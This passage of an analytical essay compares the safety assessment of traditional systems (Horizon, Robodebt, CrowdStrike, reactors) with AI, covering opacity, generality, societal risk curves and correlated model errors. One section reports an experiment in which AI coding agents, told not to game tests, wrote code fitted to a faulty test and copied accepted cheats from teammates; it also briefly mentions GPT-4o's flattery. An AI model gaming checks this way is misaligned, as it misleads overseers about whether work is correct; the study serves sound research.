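Safety assessment covered the explosion and the radiation, but not really the fear, the stigma or the loss of whole towns. As Leveson describes them, risk assessments for nuclear plants model the events leading to a release, then add factors such as weather and population density. Those factors help predict how much radiation people receive, but are of little use in predicting how thirty years of worrying about it will affect them.

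### Horizon

In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. It went into more than 10,000 branches. Most were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay it and often prosecuted those who could not explain it.

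In some cases, no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash transfer when the screen seemed to freeze. She pressed Enter several more times, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and her accounts came out £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found 112 similar events at 88 branches over about five years. In 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

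The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in 2025. It reported that about 1,000 people had been convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and at least 13 may have killed themselves. Parliament had by then quashed hundreds of convictions by statute, because the courts could not have dealt with them one at a time.

The Post Office's Horizon accounting system was complex in the sense that matters here, because the people who relied on it could not trace why it did what it did. Its errors were intermittent and invisible from the counter. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters had almost no way to get such evidence. The harm went beyond missing money to include bankruptcies, suicides and a justice system that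 convicted innocent people for more than a decade.

No functional safety standard applied, because an accounting system is not meant to protect anyone from physical danger. Perrow had classified the post office as linear and loosely coupled, which put it about as far from a nuclear plant as possible on his chart.

### Robodebt

Unlike Horizon, which had bugs, Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm even though its software calculated correctly. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported.

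Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income.

average income = (13 × A$2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

The student now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Although the division is correct, the resulting debt is wrong. To challenge such a debt, people had to find payslips that could be several years old.

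Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, but with automation the government sent about 20,000 letters a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission that reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

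A primary school pupil could do the calculation, so complexity cannot explain what happened. The scheme was dangerous because it reached hundreds of thousands of people, many of them poor, and because a government can make people pay. Here too, nobody would have considered this a matter for safety engineers. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation, but they were assessing its legality, not its safety, and officials went ahead anyway.

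### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Its software checks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on the computer with a set of patterns. The new patterns referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When it tried to read the twenty-first, it read a part of memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

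CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. People often had to repair the crashed computers one at a time, by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Hospitals postponed treatment, and many British general practitioners lost access to patients' records.

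CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect malicious software, so it is not a pure example of a traditional system. But the part that failed was an ordinary rule interpreter, and the same mistake could have happened in a product without any AI. Although the mistake was simple, the dependencies among the organisations relying on the product were complex, and few of them can have known how many of their suppliers used it too. This was a common-cause failure on a scale that the builders of four-channel reactor protection never had to consider.

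CrowdStrike's software received only patchy safety assessment. The company told customers in its terms that the product was not meant for hazardous settings that needed fail-safe performance. Hospitals used it on ordinary office computers, which they then came to depend on to treat patients.

Social media recommendation algorithms are AI because they learn from users' behaviour, and Fearnley and Habli already count them as AI. They therefore can't serve as a fifth case of what systems do without AI, even though they reached billions of people before ChatGPT was released and many researchers blame them for social harm.

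### Complexity and reach come apart

| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Low complexity** | A relief valve on one pressure vessel | Robodebt's averaging rule; hand-operated railway couplings |
| **High complexity** | NASA's experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software | Chernobyl; Horizon; the CrowdStrike outage |

The example of railway couplings comes from Leveson's history. American railway workers used to step between moving wagons to join them by hand. Between 1888 and 1894 this killed 16,000 of them and crippled 170,000, while managers blamed the workers' carelessness. After Congress required automatic couplers, deaths and injuries fell sharply.

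Some of these placements are debatable. Robodebt's rule was simple, but the department running it was complex, and Perrow's chart classifies welfare agencies that way. The CrowdStrike outage would move up a row if we counted only the faulty file. Still, all four boxes contain at least one case, which could not happen if complexity and reach always rose together.

The harm to society is in the right-hand column, which includes both simple and complex systems. The couplings and the averaging rule were about equally simple and both reached across a country, but the couplings crushed hands, while the averaging rule frightened people into paying money they did not owe. The harms differed because of what each system was attached to. Robodebt's averaging rule was attached to the government's power to collect debts, as Horizon was to the Post Office's power to prosecute. In these cases, limited reach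 may have constrained the kinds of harm older systems could do, but limited complexity did not.

### A weaker claim, and a rival explanation

The best way to defend the claim that systems without AI were simple and narrow is to limit it to systems that safety engineers were responsible for. Horizon and Robodebt were never among these, so perhaps they are not relevant. Most of the systems that safety engineers did oversee had a fixed purpose and a bounded domain, such as stopping a train or shutting down a reactor. Fearnley and Habli say something close to this when they describe older systems as "typically static and domain specific".

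This weaker claim is probably true, and Chernobyl does not refute it, since a reactor has one purpose and a fence around it. But Chernobyl does show that a fixed purpose does not limit the harm a system can do. The reply is also partly circular. Safety engineers assessed brakes and reactors because those could injure people, and left out accounting software because it apparently could not, so the systems they assessed naturally did mainly physical harm. Fearnley and Habli need the nature of these systems to explain why engineers focused on physical harm, but that focus was part of the reason engineers chose to assess them.

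In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson defines safety as freedom from whatever losses a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and she counts procedures, policies and organisations as things that people engineer. Under these definitions, a safety engineer could have examined Robodebt.

A rival explanation for the short list of harms is that traditional systems did harm communities and institutions, and engineers left those harms to courts, auditors, tribunals and ombudsmen. The clearest evidence comes from Three Mile Island. After the accident, a residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy opposed the restart of the plant's undamaged reactor, arguing that a restart would cause severe psychological harm to people nearby and damage the stability and cohesiveness of their communities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to consider this, and in 1983 the US Supreme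 Court ruled that environmental law did not require it to. The justices were willing to assume that health includes psychological health, but they thought the link between a *risk* of an accident and the residents' distress was too remote for the law to cover.

This is only one case, and it concerned an environmental statute rather than an engineering standard. But more than forty years ago, residents explicitly described both a psychological and a systemic harm to the body responsible for nuclear safety. That body excluded both harms for reasons unrelated to the simplicity of reactors. Robodebt fits the same pattern, since tribunal members were already rejecting its debts in 2017. Horizon fits less well, because the courts that should have caught the harm were helping to cause it.

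Harm is still easier to foresee in a system with a fixed purpose. An analyst studying Horizon in 1999 could have started from one obvious hazard, a branch account that shows a false shortfall, and traced how it could lead to a wrongful conviction in three or four steps. The contracts and the power to prosecute were already documented. Nobody did this analysis, though it would have revealed the danger. It is much harder to know where to start such an analysis for a system that people can use for almost anything.

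In one passage, Fearnley and Habli say more cautiously that AI's new harms were "improbable" with older technology, which is easier to defend than saying that older systems could not cause them. But this is a claim about how often such harms happen, which a few notorious cases cannot settle. Perrow complained that investigators who blame an accident on certain conditions never visit the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Likewise, nobody has held a public inquiry into the thousands of accounting systems that never led to anyone being imprisoned.

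## What does greater complexity change?

Simplicity helps engineers find hazards before anyone gets hurt, though a system as simple as Robodebt can still do great harm. Engineers can write down what a simple system should do, trace why it did something, list where people will use it, test its parts separately, and assume that next month's version will behave like this month's. AI makes all of this harder, though engineers of traditional systems sometimes couldn't do these things either.

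### Writing down what the system is for

People ordering a relief valve for a plant can specify exactly how fast it must open and at what pressure. People buying AI often want something they cannot specify so precisely, such as considerate driving or good medical advice. Habli calls the gap between what people intend and what they specify "under-specificity". The idea comes from *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), which calls it the semantic gap and gives three causes: the surroundings are unpredictable, the system is complex and may change with use, and the system takes over decisions that people used to make by judgement.

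One case is AI Clinician, a research system that advises doctors on treating sepsis in intensive care. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid or with drugs called vasopressors, and they disagree about the right balance. For each four-hour window, AI Clinician uses 48 measurements to put the patient into one of 750 categories. It then recommends one of five dose levels for each treatment.

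The doctors' intention is to cure the patient, while the system's specification is to choose the doses most likely to move the patient into a category with a better score. A doctor at the bedside could tell a dehydrated patient from one with too much fluid. But the system cannot examine anyone, and the hospital's electronic records don't capture all the fluid a patient loses, so the system could put both patients in the same category and give them the same advice. More fluid could be dangerous for the patient who already has too much.

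Checking AI Clinician against its specification will not reveal this hazard, because the system meets the specification. Average results could also hide it, since overall the system recommended less fluid than doctors had given. Burton and colleagues describe the system as fairly easy to explain, so under-specificity can hide a hazard even when the model is not especially opaque.

### Tracing why it did something

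With machine learning, a car can learn to recognise pedestrians from examples without anyone having to define a pedestrian. Burton and colleagues argue that the specification problem remains, because engineers must now show that what the car learned matches what they mean by "pedestrian".

In one illustration, a car's software gives an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

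An engineer drawing a fault tree for "the car hits a pedestrian" can trace most branches to ordinary causes, such as a worn brake or a dead camera. But the engineer gets stuck at "the software mistakes the pedestrian for a sign", because the error doesn't come from a written rule that the engineer could inspect. The trigger might be the light, the angle or the pedestrian's coat. Without knowing which, the engineer cannot say how often the error will happen, or whether every car of that model will make it on the same foggy morning.

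The hazard could also fall outside the scope of the assessment. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and here no part has malfunctioned. Burton and colleagues noted that an extension for such cases existed in 2019, but that it focused on driver assistance rather than highly automated driving.

Engineers can reduce the danger without understanding the software, for example by adding radar and comparing its results with the camera's. This adds parts and expense, and it works only if the radar doesn't fail in the same scenes as the camera, which is the same independence problem as in the pressure vessel.

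### Knowing where people will use it

Carmakers can also restrict automated driving to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, or to city districts they have mapped in detail. This restores some of the limits that made older systems easier to assess, but the car can then do less.

General-purpose AI is valuable largely because it lacks such restrictions. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to use AI assistants as research assistants, tutors, counsellors and companions. Habli says developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context. He considers hazard analysis challenging but feasible for AI with a specific purpose, and much harder for general-purpose models.

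A clinic might use a general-purpose model for advice about medicines. Habli gives the example of an unsafe recommendation that comes from marketing material in the model's training data. The developer could search the data for such material but may not know that a clinic is relying on the model for doses. The clinic knows how its nurses use the answers but can't inspect the data. Both could therefore be diligent and still miss the hazard.

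The clinic can still analyse its own use, list "recommends an unsafe dose" as a hazard, and have a pharmacist check every answer. But it cannot estimate how often the pharmacist will need to catch an error, and the method for setting the valve's requirement started from that kind of estimate.

### Testing the parts one at a time

Gabriel and colleagues also complained that researchers mostly evaluate AI models in isolation, and called for studies of how assistants affect one another. The clearest recent evidence that these effects matter comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which describes 17 experiments run at Harvard Business School with 20,111 AI agents. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

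Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were instructed not to game the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Some cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

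A better test of single agents would have revealed part of this. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any teammate's work. Other results would have been hard to find by testing agents alone. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the shared file also cheated.

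In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 could do either. By the end of the first problem, 30% of those 191 agents were cheating in networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

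An engineer would have predicted few cheats from agents that saw nobody else's work, since 2 of 159 such agents cheated in a separate experiment with teams of 256.

predicted cheaters per network = 191 × (2 ÷ 159) ≈ 2

observed in silent networks = 191 × 0.30 ≈ 57

Copying may not explain the whole difference. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, although they had no cheat to copy. This is also a group effect, so a test of one agent would miss it. A company could test its coding agent alone, find almost no cheating, and then let hundreds of copies work in one shared code repository, where faulty programs pass the checks and go into use.

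The experiments provide much weaker evidence about society. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that testing single agents is sufficient, but it can't show how often groups of agents misbehave in real work. Vaid made honest success impossible in every task and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The networks contained no customers, auditors or courts, and no institutions that the cheating could damage. Even within the networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated. Results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

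### Assuming that the system stays the same

The differences between models in Vaid's study suggest what an update could do, though Vaid did not study updates. One possible safeguard is to admit in the shared file that the test is faulty. Such a note cut cheating from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% with the related model gpt-5.6-luna. A company that tested the note on gpt-5.6-terra and later switched to gpt-5.6-luna would expect it to halve cheating, but about four in five of its agents would still cheat.

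Traditional systems changed after assessment too, and some of the incidents in the British study of control systems began with such changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. After a series of fatal accidents, airlines had to ground the whole fleet for over a year.

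Burton and colleagues expect engineers to keep amending the specification of an automated car after people start using it. Engineers can compare the old and new drawings of a valve, see that the spring is stiffer, and reassess whatever depends on the spring. But comparing the billions of numbers in two versions of a neural network doesn't show them which behaviours have changed. Frequent updates are therefore a much bigger problem when the model is opaque, because engineers may have to repeat the whole assessment instead of only the affected part.

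### Were older systems any easier to see into?

Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how much greater complexity changes. They write that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that most of the lessons from earlier disasters still apply. Their examples include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were overconfident in its design and discounted reports of harm. The operators at Three Mile Island and the subpostmasters using Horizon couldn't see what was happening inside their systems either.

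Their AI example is a model that US healthcare providers used to identify high-risk patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly worried about bias but still missed this. A printed form using the same proxy would have produced the same error, so it is hard to blame the complexity of machine learning.

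I think the comparison is much weaker for opacity.

The developers of a large neural network, like its operators, often lack an explanation of its behavior. In the Horizon and Boeing cases, the operators lacked an explanation that somebody else had or could get. Fujitsu could find Horizon's duplicated transfers once it looked, and engineers at Boeing could have explained the subsystem to the pilots.

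Interpretability researchers can recover some of what happens inside a model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe scored the model's internal state on a scale from 0 (resembling its state when working alone) to 1 (resembling its state after being told that cheating was allowed). Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that the model treated acceptance as partial permission, although the margins of error overlap. But a probe detects only what a researcher chose to look for, whereas an engineer can read all of a valve's trigger logic.

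### What a proof can cover

AI can also make ordinary software easier to assess. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has some property, used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

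The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test's expected result into a precise mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, which covers every input within its limits rather than only those a fuzz test tries. A proof checker called Rocq verified the proof, so nobody has to rely on Claude to be right.

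EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out those limits. The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. They apply to 239 specified entry points to the libraries and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and they do not rule out other bugs.

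This is a remarkable result, and the work took only a few weeks. But a proof needs a specification, and here the fuzz tests supplied one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, though their point does not depend on that. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a related difficulty: automated tools rarely detect bugs that break only the implicit rules for how a program should work.

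"Does not crash" is a specification because a crash is a state that a mathematical model of the computer can include. Harm to users happens to people outside that model, so "does not harm users" is not a specification. The advice "take two more tablets" could help one patient and poison another, even though the words are the same. To prove that a chatbot's advice is harmless, someone would need a mathematical definition of harm and a model of everyone who might read the advice.

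Engineers could prove a substitute property, such as "never names a drug on this list". The proof would not cover dangerous advice that names no listed drug, so the semantic gap would remain. Engineers could even have proved that Robodebt's program divided correctly.

### Differences of degree and of kind

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues conclude in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that engineers must supplement them. That seems right wherever engineers can still do the same analysis by working more or narrowing the system. By this test, under-specificity in a single-purpose system is a difference of degree. Burton and colleagues concede that capturing people's intentions was already a general problem in complex systems. Frequent updating is also a difference of degree, since engineers can repeat an assessment if they have the time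 and money.

Group behaviour among AI agents brings into software a problem that safety engineers already knew from staff. People copy violations that others accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which Kroll and colleagues cite. Group behaviour looks more like a difference of kind when agents are compared with mechanical parts such as valves, which do not copy one another's faults, but people have always been part of these systems too. Agents are also easier to study than staff, because researchers can run the same group repeatedly with one planted rule-breaker, which they cannot do with an organisation like NASA.

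Opacity is a difference of kind for now, because nobody wrote the rules an AI model follows, so engineers cannot look them up. Better interpretability could reduce it to a difference of degree. Generality is a difference of kind for anyone assessing a model before release, because a hazard analysis starts from a specific use and the developer has not specified one. A clinic that adopts the model for one job can specify that use. Its engineers then face the more familiar problem of a complicated component whose inner workings they cannot inspect.

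## What does wider reach change?

A clinic that assesses its use of a general-purpose model has to consider its own patients. The developer might have a billion other users, and a fault too rare for any one clinic to notice could hurt thousands of them. Part of this difference comes from the number of users. The rest depends on whether users are harmed separately or together, which can't be determined from the average harm per user.

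### The same risk for more people

If every user runs the same risk, then:

expected cases per year = number of users × yearly risk to each user

Suppose a product has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each user in a given year. With 10,000 users, it would cause about one case of harm per century. With a billion users, it would cause about 1,000 a year, although each user's risk is the same.

Small trials are nearly useless for detecting rare harms. If a product harms one in a million users each year, a company that gives it to 10,000 people for a year has a 99% chance of seeing no cases. It would then learn about the problem only after a wide release, and only if somebody counted the cases and connected them with the product.

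High total harm doesn't by itself make a product unsafe, because benefits grow with reach too. The UK's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) how it decides which risks to allow. It puts the individual risk of death from electricity at around one in a million a year, and adds that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, for example by heating homes and running life-support machines.

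But reach does change how much a company should spend on precautions. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites, valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008. A company had to take a precaution unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the guide mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit.

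Suppose a fix costs £10 million a year and removes a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for each user. With 10,000 users, the benefit is worth £16,500 a year, so the fix costs about 600 times what it is worth. With a billion users, the benefit is worth £1.65 billion a year, and the company could not justify refusing to pay. On this point the older rule works for AI unchanged, because it already requires companies to do more to make widely used products safe.

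The formula also assumes that everyone runs the same risk, which is unlikely for a chatbot. If all 1,000 cases happen among the most vulnerable 1% of users, those 10 million people each face a risk of one in 10,000. HSE considers a risk of death at that level unacceptable when it is imposed on the public. HSE often assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, instead of the average person. For a chatbot, that person could be a depressed teenager who talks to it for hours every night.

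### Two products with the same average

Two hypothetical products each have a billion users, and each exposes every user to a one in a million risk of harm per year. In the first product, the harm is scattered across independent cases. One user misreads an answer about a dose, and another follows bad advice about a ladder. In the second, the harm is clustered because it all comes from a single fault, such as an error that an update might introduce. The fault has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any year. If it appears, it harms one user in 1,000, which is a million people at once.

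| | Scattered product | Clustered product |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each user | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cases per year | 1,000 | 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 |
| Typical year | 900 to 1,100 cases | No cases |
| The worst year in 1,000 | About 1,100 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
| Chance of ten years without a case | Practically zero | 99% |

After ten years without a case, the clustered product has the same record as a harmless one. The scattered product's cases start within days, so the company can study them and reduce the risk. Hospitals could also cope with three extra patients a day worldwide, but not with a million in a week.

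The clustered product has a common-cause failure, like the two barriers that read one pressure sensor. Here, a million people use copies of one model, and their conversations fail together. Adding copies provides no redundancy, and a user who asks the same model again does not get an independent opinion.

The CrowdStrike outage and the excessive flattery from OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 each began with one update that a company sent to a huge number of people. But central control also makes repairs easier. A developer can replace a faulty chatbot for everyone in an afternoon, while fixing a design flaw in a valve used in ten thousand plants requires a visit to each one.

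### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a given period. Under HSE's guidelines, a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 is unacceptable for most workers. The limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE considers a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable for anyone.

By this measure the scattered and clustered products are equally safe, and both are on the edge of the broadly acceptable range. Long before chatbots, HSE wrote that an activity can pose a low average risk to each person while its total risk across the population is still unacceptable, as the political response to events such as railway disasters suggests.

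Societal risk is the relationship between how often an event happens and how many people it affects. Engineers usually draw it as an F–N curve, where F is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. To construct the curve, they list every accident the system could have, with its frequency and number of deaths, then add up the frequencies starting from the deadliest (Evans and Høj, 2023, *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*).

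Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident:

| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of this accident | F: yearly frequency of N or more deaths | Highest F allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The limits in the last column come from a single judgement. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this limit on the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. Like Starr's limit for nuclear power, it is based on a risk people already lived with.

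HSE's criterion is one point, not a line. To get a line, HSE's guide for inspectors assumed a slope of minus one on a chart with logarithmic axes. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times as rare:

highest allowable F = (50 × 1/5,000) ÷ N = 0.01 ÷ N

All three points for the plant in the table lie on this line, so the plant just passes. HSE treated the line as less binding than its limits on individual risk. When it wrote the guide, its policy was not to enforce improvements where the only problem was societal risk.

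### A million deaths on a line meant for fifty

Extending the line to a million deaths gives a limit of 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁸ a year, which is once in 100 million years. If the clustered product's harms were fatal, it would kill a million people once in 1,000 years on average, which is 100,000 times the limit.

If its accidents are fatal, the scattered product fails by the same factor. It has 1,000 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person, and the line allows one such accident every hundred years. The factors match because, with a slope of minus one, a single accident that kills a million people counts the same as a million accidents that kill one each. A regulator who considers the clustered product worse would need a steeper line. In its guide, however, HSE reported that recent research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents, and it preferred to measure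 the expected number of deaths.

The extended line is only an illustration. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit even burst dams or crushes at sports stadiums, and the line gives absurd results for a product that a whole country uses. In the late 1990s, domestic and other gas use killed about one in 1.51 million people in Great Britain each year, or roughly 38 people. If they died one at a time, fatal gas accidents were almost 4,000 times as frequent as the line allows. HSE responded by pursuing negligent landlords rather than banning gas.

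There is also no way to show that a product meets such a limit. One failure in 100 million years is nearly 900 times rarer than the lowest dangerous failure rate that IEC 61508 lets engineers specify for a single system that runs continuously. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, explains that an F–N limit depends on a starting point, a slope and a cut-off. Ministers considering Canvey Island did not choose any of these with a million deaths in mind, and a society might well decide that no frequency is low enough for that many deaths.

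Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to such lines altogether because they can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. For example, the plant in the table passes with 0.027 expected deaths a year (0.0002 × 50 + 0.0008 × 10 + 0.009 × 1), but a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years fails with less than half as many, 0.0125 a year.

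Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, which means rating how bad each outcome is and reducing the average badness. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate deaths can include that in the calculation, but has to state how much worse. This seems to me a better way to compare the two products than any line, though someone has to quantify how bad a catastrophe would be.

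F–N curves are even harder to use for slow or non-fatal harm. An explosion is one event with a countable number of deaths, but if a chatbot update contributes to 300 suicides over a year, an analyst could record one event with 300 deaths or 300 events with one death each, and the two curves would look completely different. F–N curves also count only deaths, so one for Chernobyl would leave out the evacuations and the anxiety. Including non-fatal harm would require weighting it, and HSE concedes that nobody agrees even on how to weigh a child's death against an older person's, let alone a death against ten thousand cases of depression.

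HSE usually cannot estimate how much years of exposure to a chemical at work raise the risk of cancer or asthma. Where the chemical seems to have a safe threshold, HSE instead took the level at which researchers had seen no adverse effects and applied a safety margin. A similar method might suit heavy chatbot use better than an F–N curve, but researchers would first have to find out how harm varies with hours of use and who is most sensitive.

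### People in crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures on psychological harm at this scale. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that these percentages represented 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively.

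ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rates had stayed the same, the figures would now be about 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. But the rates have probably changed, since OpenAI has released new models. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

These numbers don't establish whether ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Every large population includes people who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it, perhaps because talking helps. To measure causation, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or compare users who received an update at different times. The three groups also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

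Even the number of people in crisis is uncertain, because OpenAI had to accept some false positives to find most of the real cases. Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania among users were 0.03%, and OpenAI's system caught every case but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of users. The system would classify more than 99.9% of users correctly, but over half of the people it flagged would have neither condition.

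The estimates do show how much depends on a single model's behaviour. If 1.2 million people a week discuss suicide with it, each percentage point in its rate of bad responses affects 12,000 people a week. OpenAI estimated that, in conversations about self-harm and suicide, its latest update had cut by 65% the responses that fell short of its own standards. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, compliance with those standards rose from 77% to 91%. Because an update changes the model for everyone who uses it, a bad one could worsen responses as widely as this one improved them.

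### Would a choice of models help?

If a billion people were split among ten different models, an accident that would have harmed a million people at once would harm 100,000, but only if the models' faults were independent. Such accidents would happen ten times as often, though hospitals and governments would probably find each one easier to cope with.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

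Suppose a company compares two models' answers and checks any disagreement by hand. Of 100 questions that both models get wrong, it would catch 67 if the models chose wrong answers at random, but only 40 at the measured rate of agreement. The second model is still a barrier, but a weaker one than you would expect given that a different developer built it.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

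Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, each employer may do best by adopting the most accurate scoring rule, but if all employers adopt it, their mistakes coincide and society as a whole can be worse off.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been ones any sensible employer would reject, so the gap may not be entirely due to error. But applying elsewhere won't help an applicant whom the models misjudge.

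Monoculture had advantages too. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted if every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models made similar mistakes.

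Some evidence of correlated errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By this measure, two people who independently forecast 50% for each of the same coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors. Any two forecasters facing the same unpredictable events will have correlated errors, so the models' correlations need to be compared with those of independent forecasters. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

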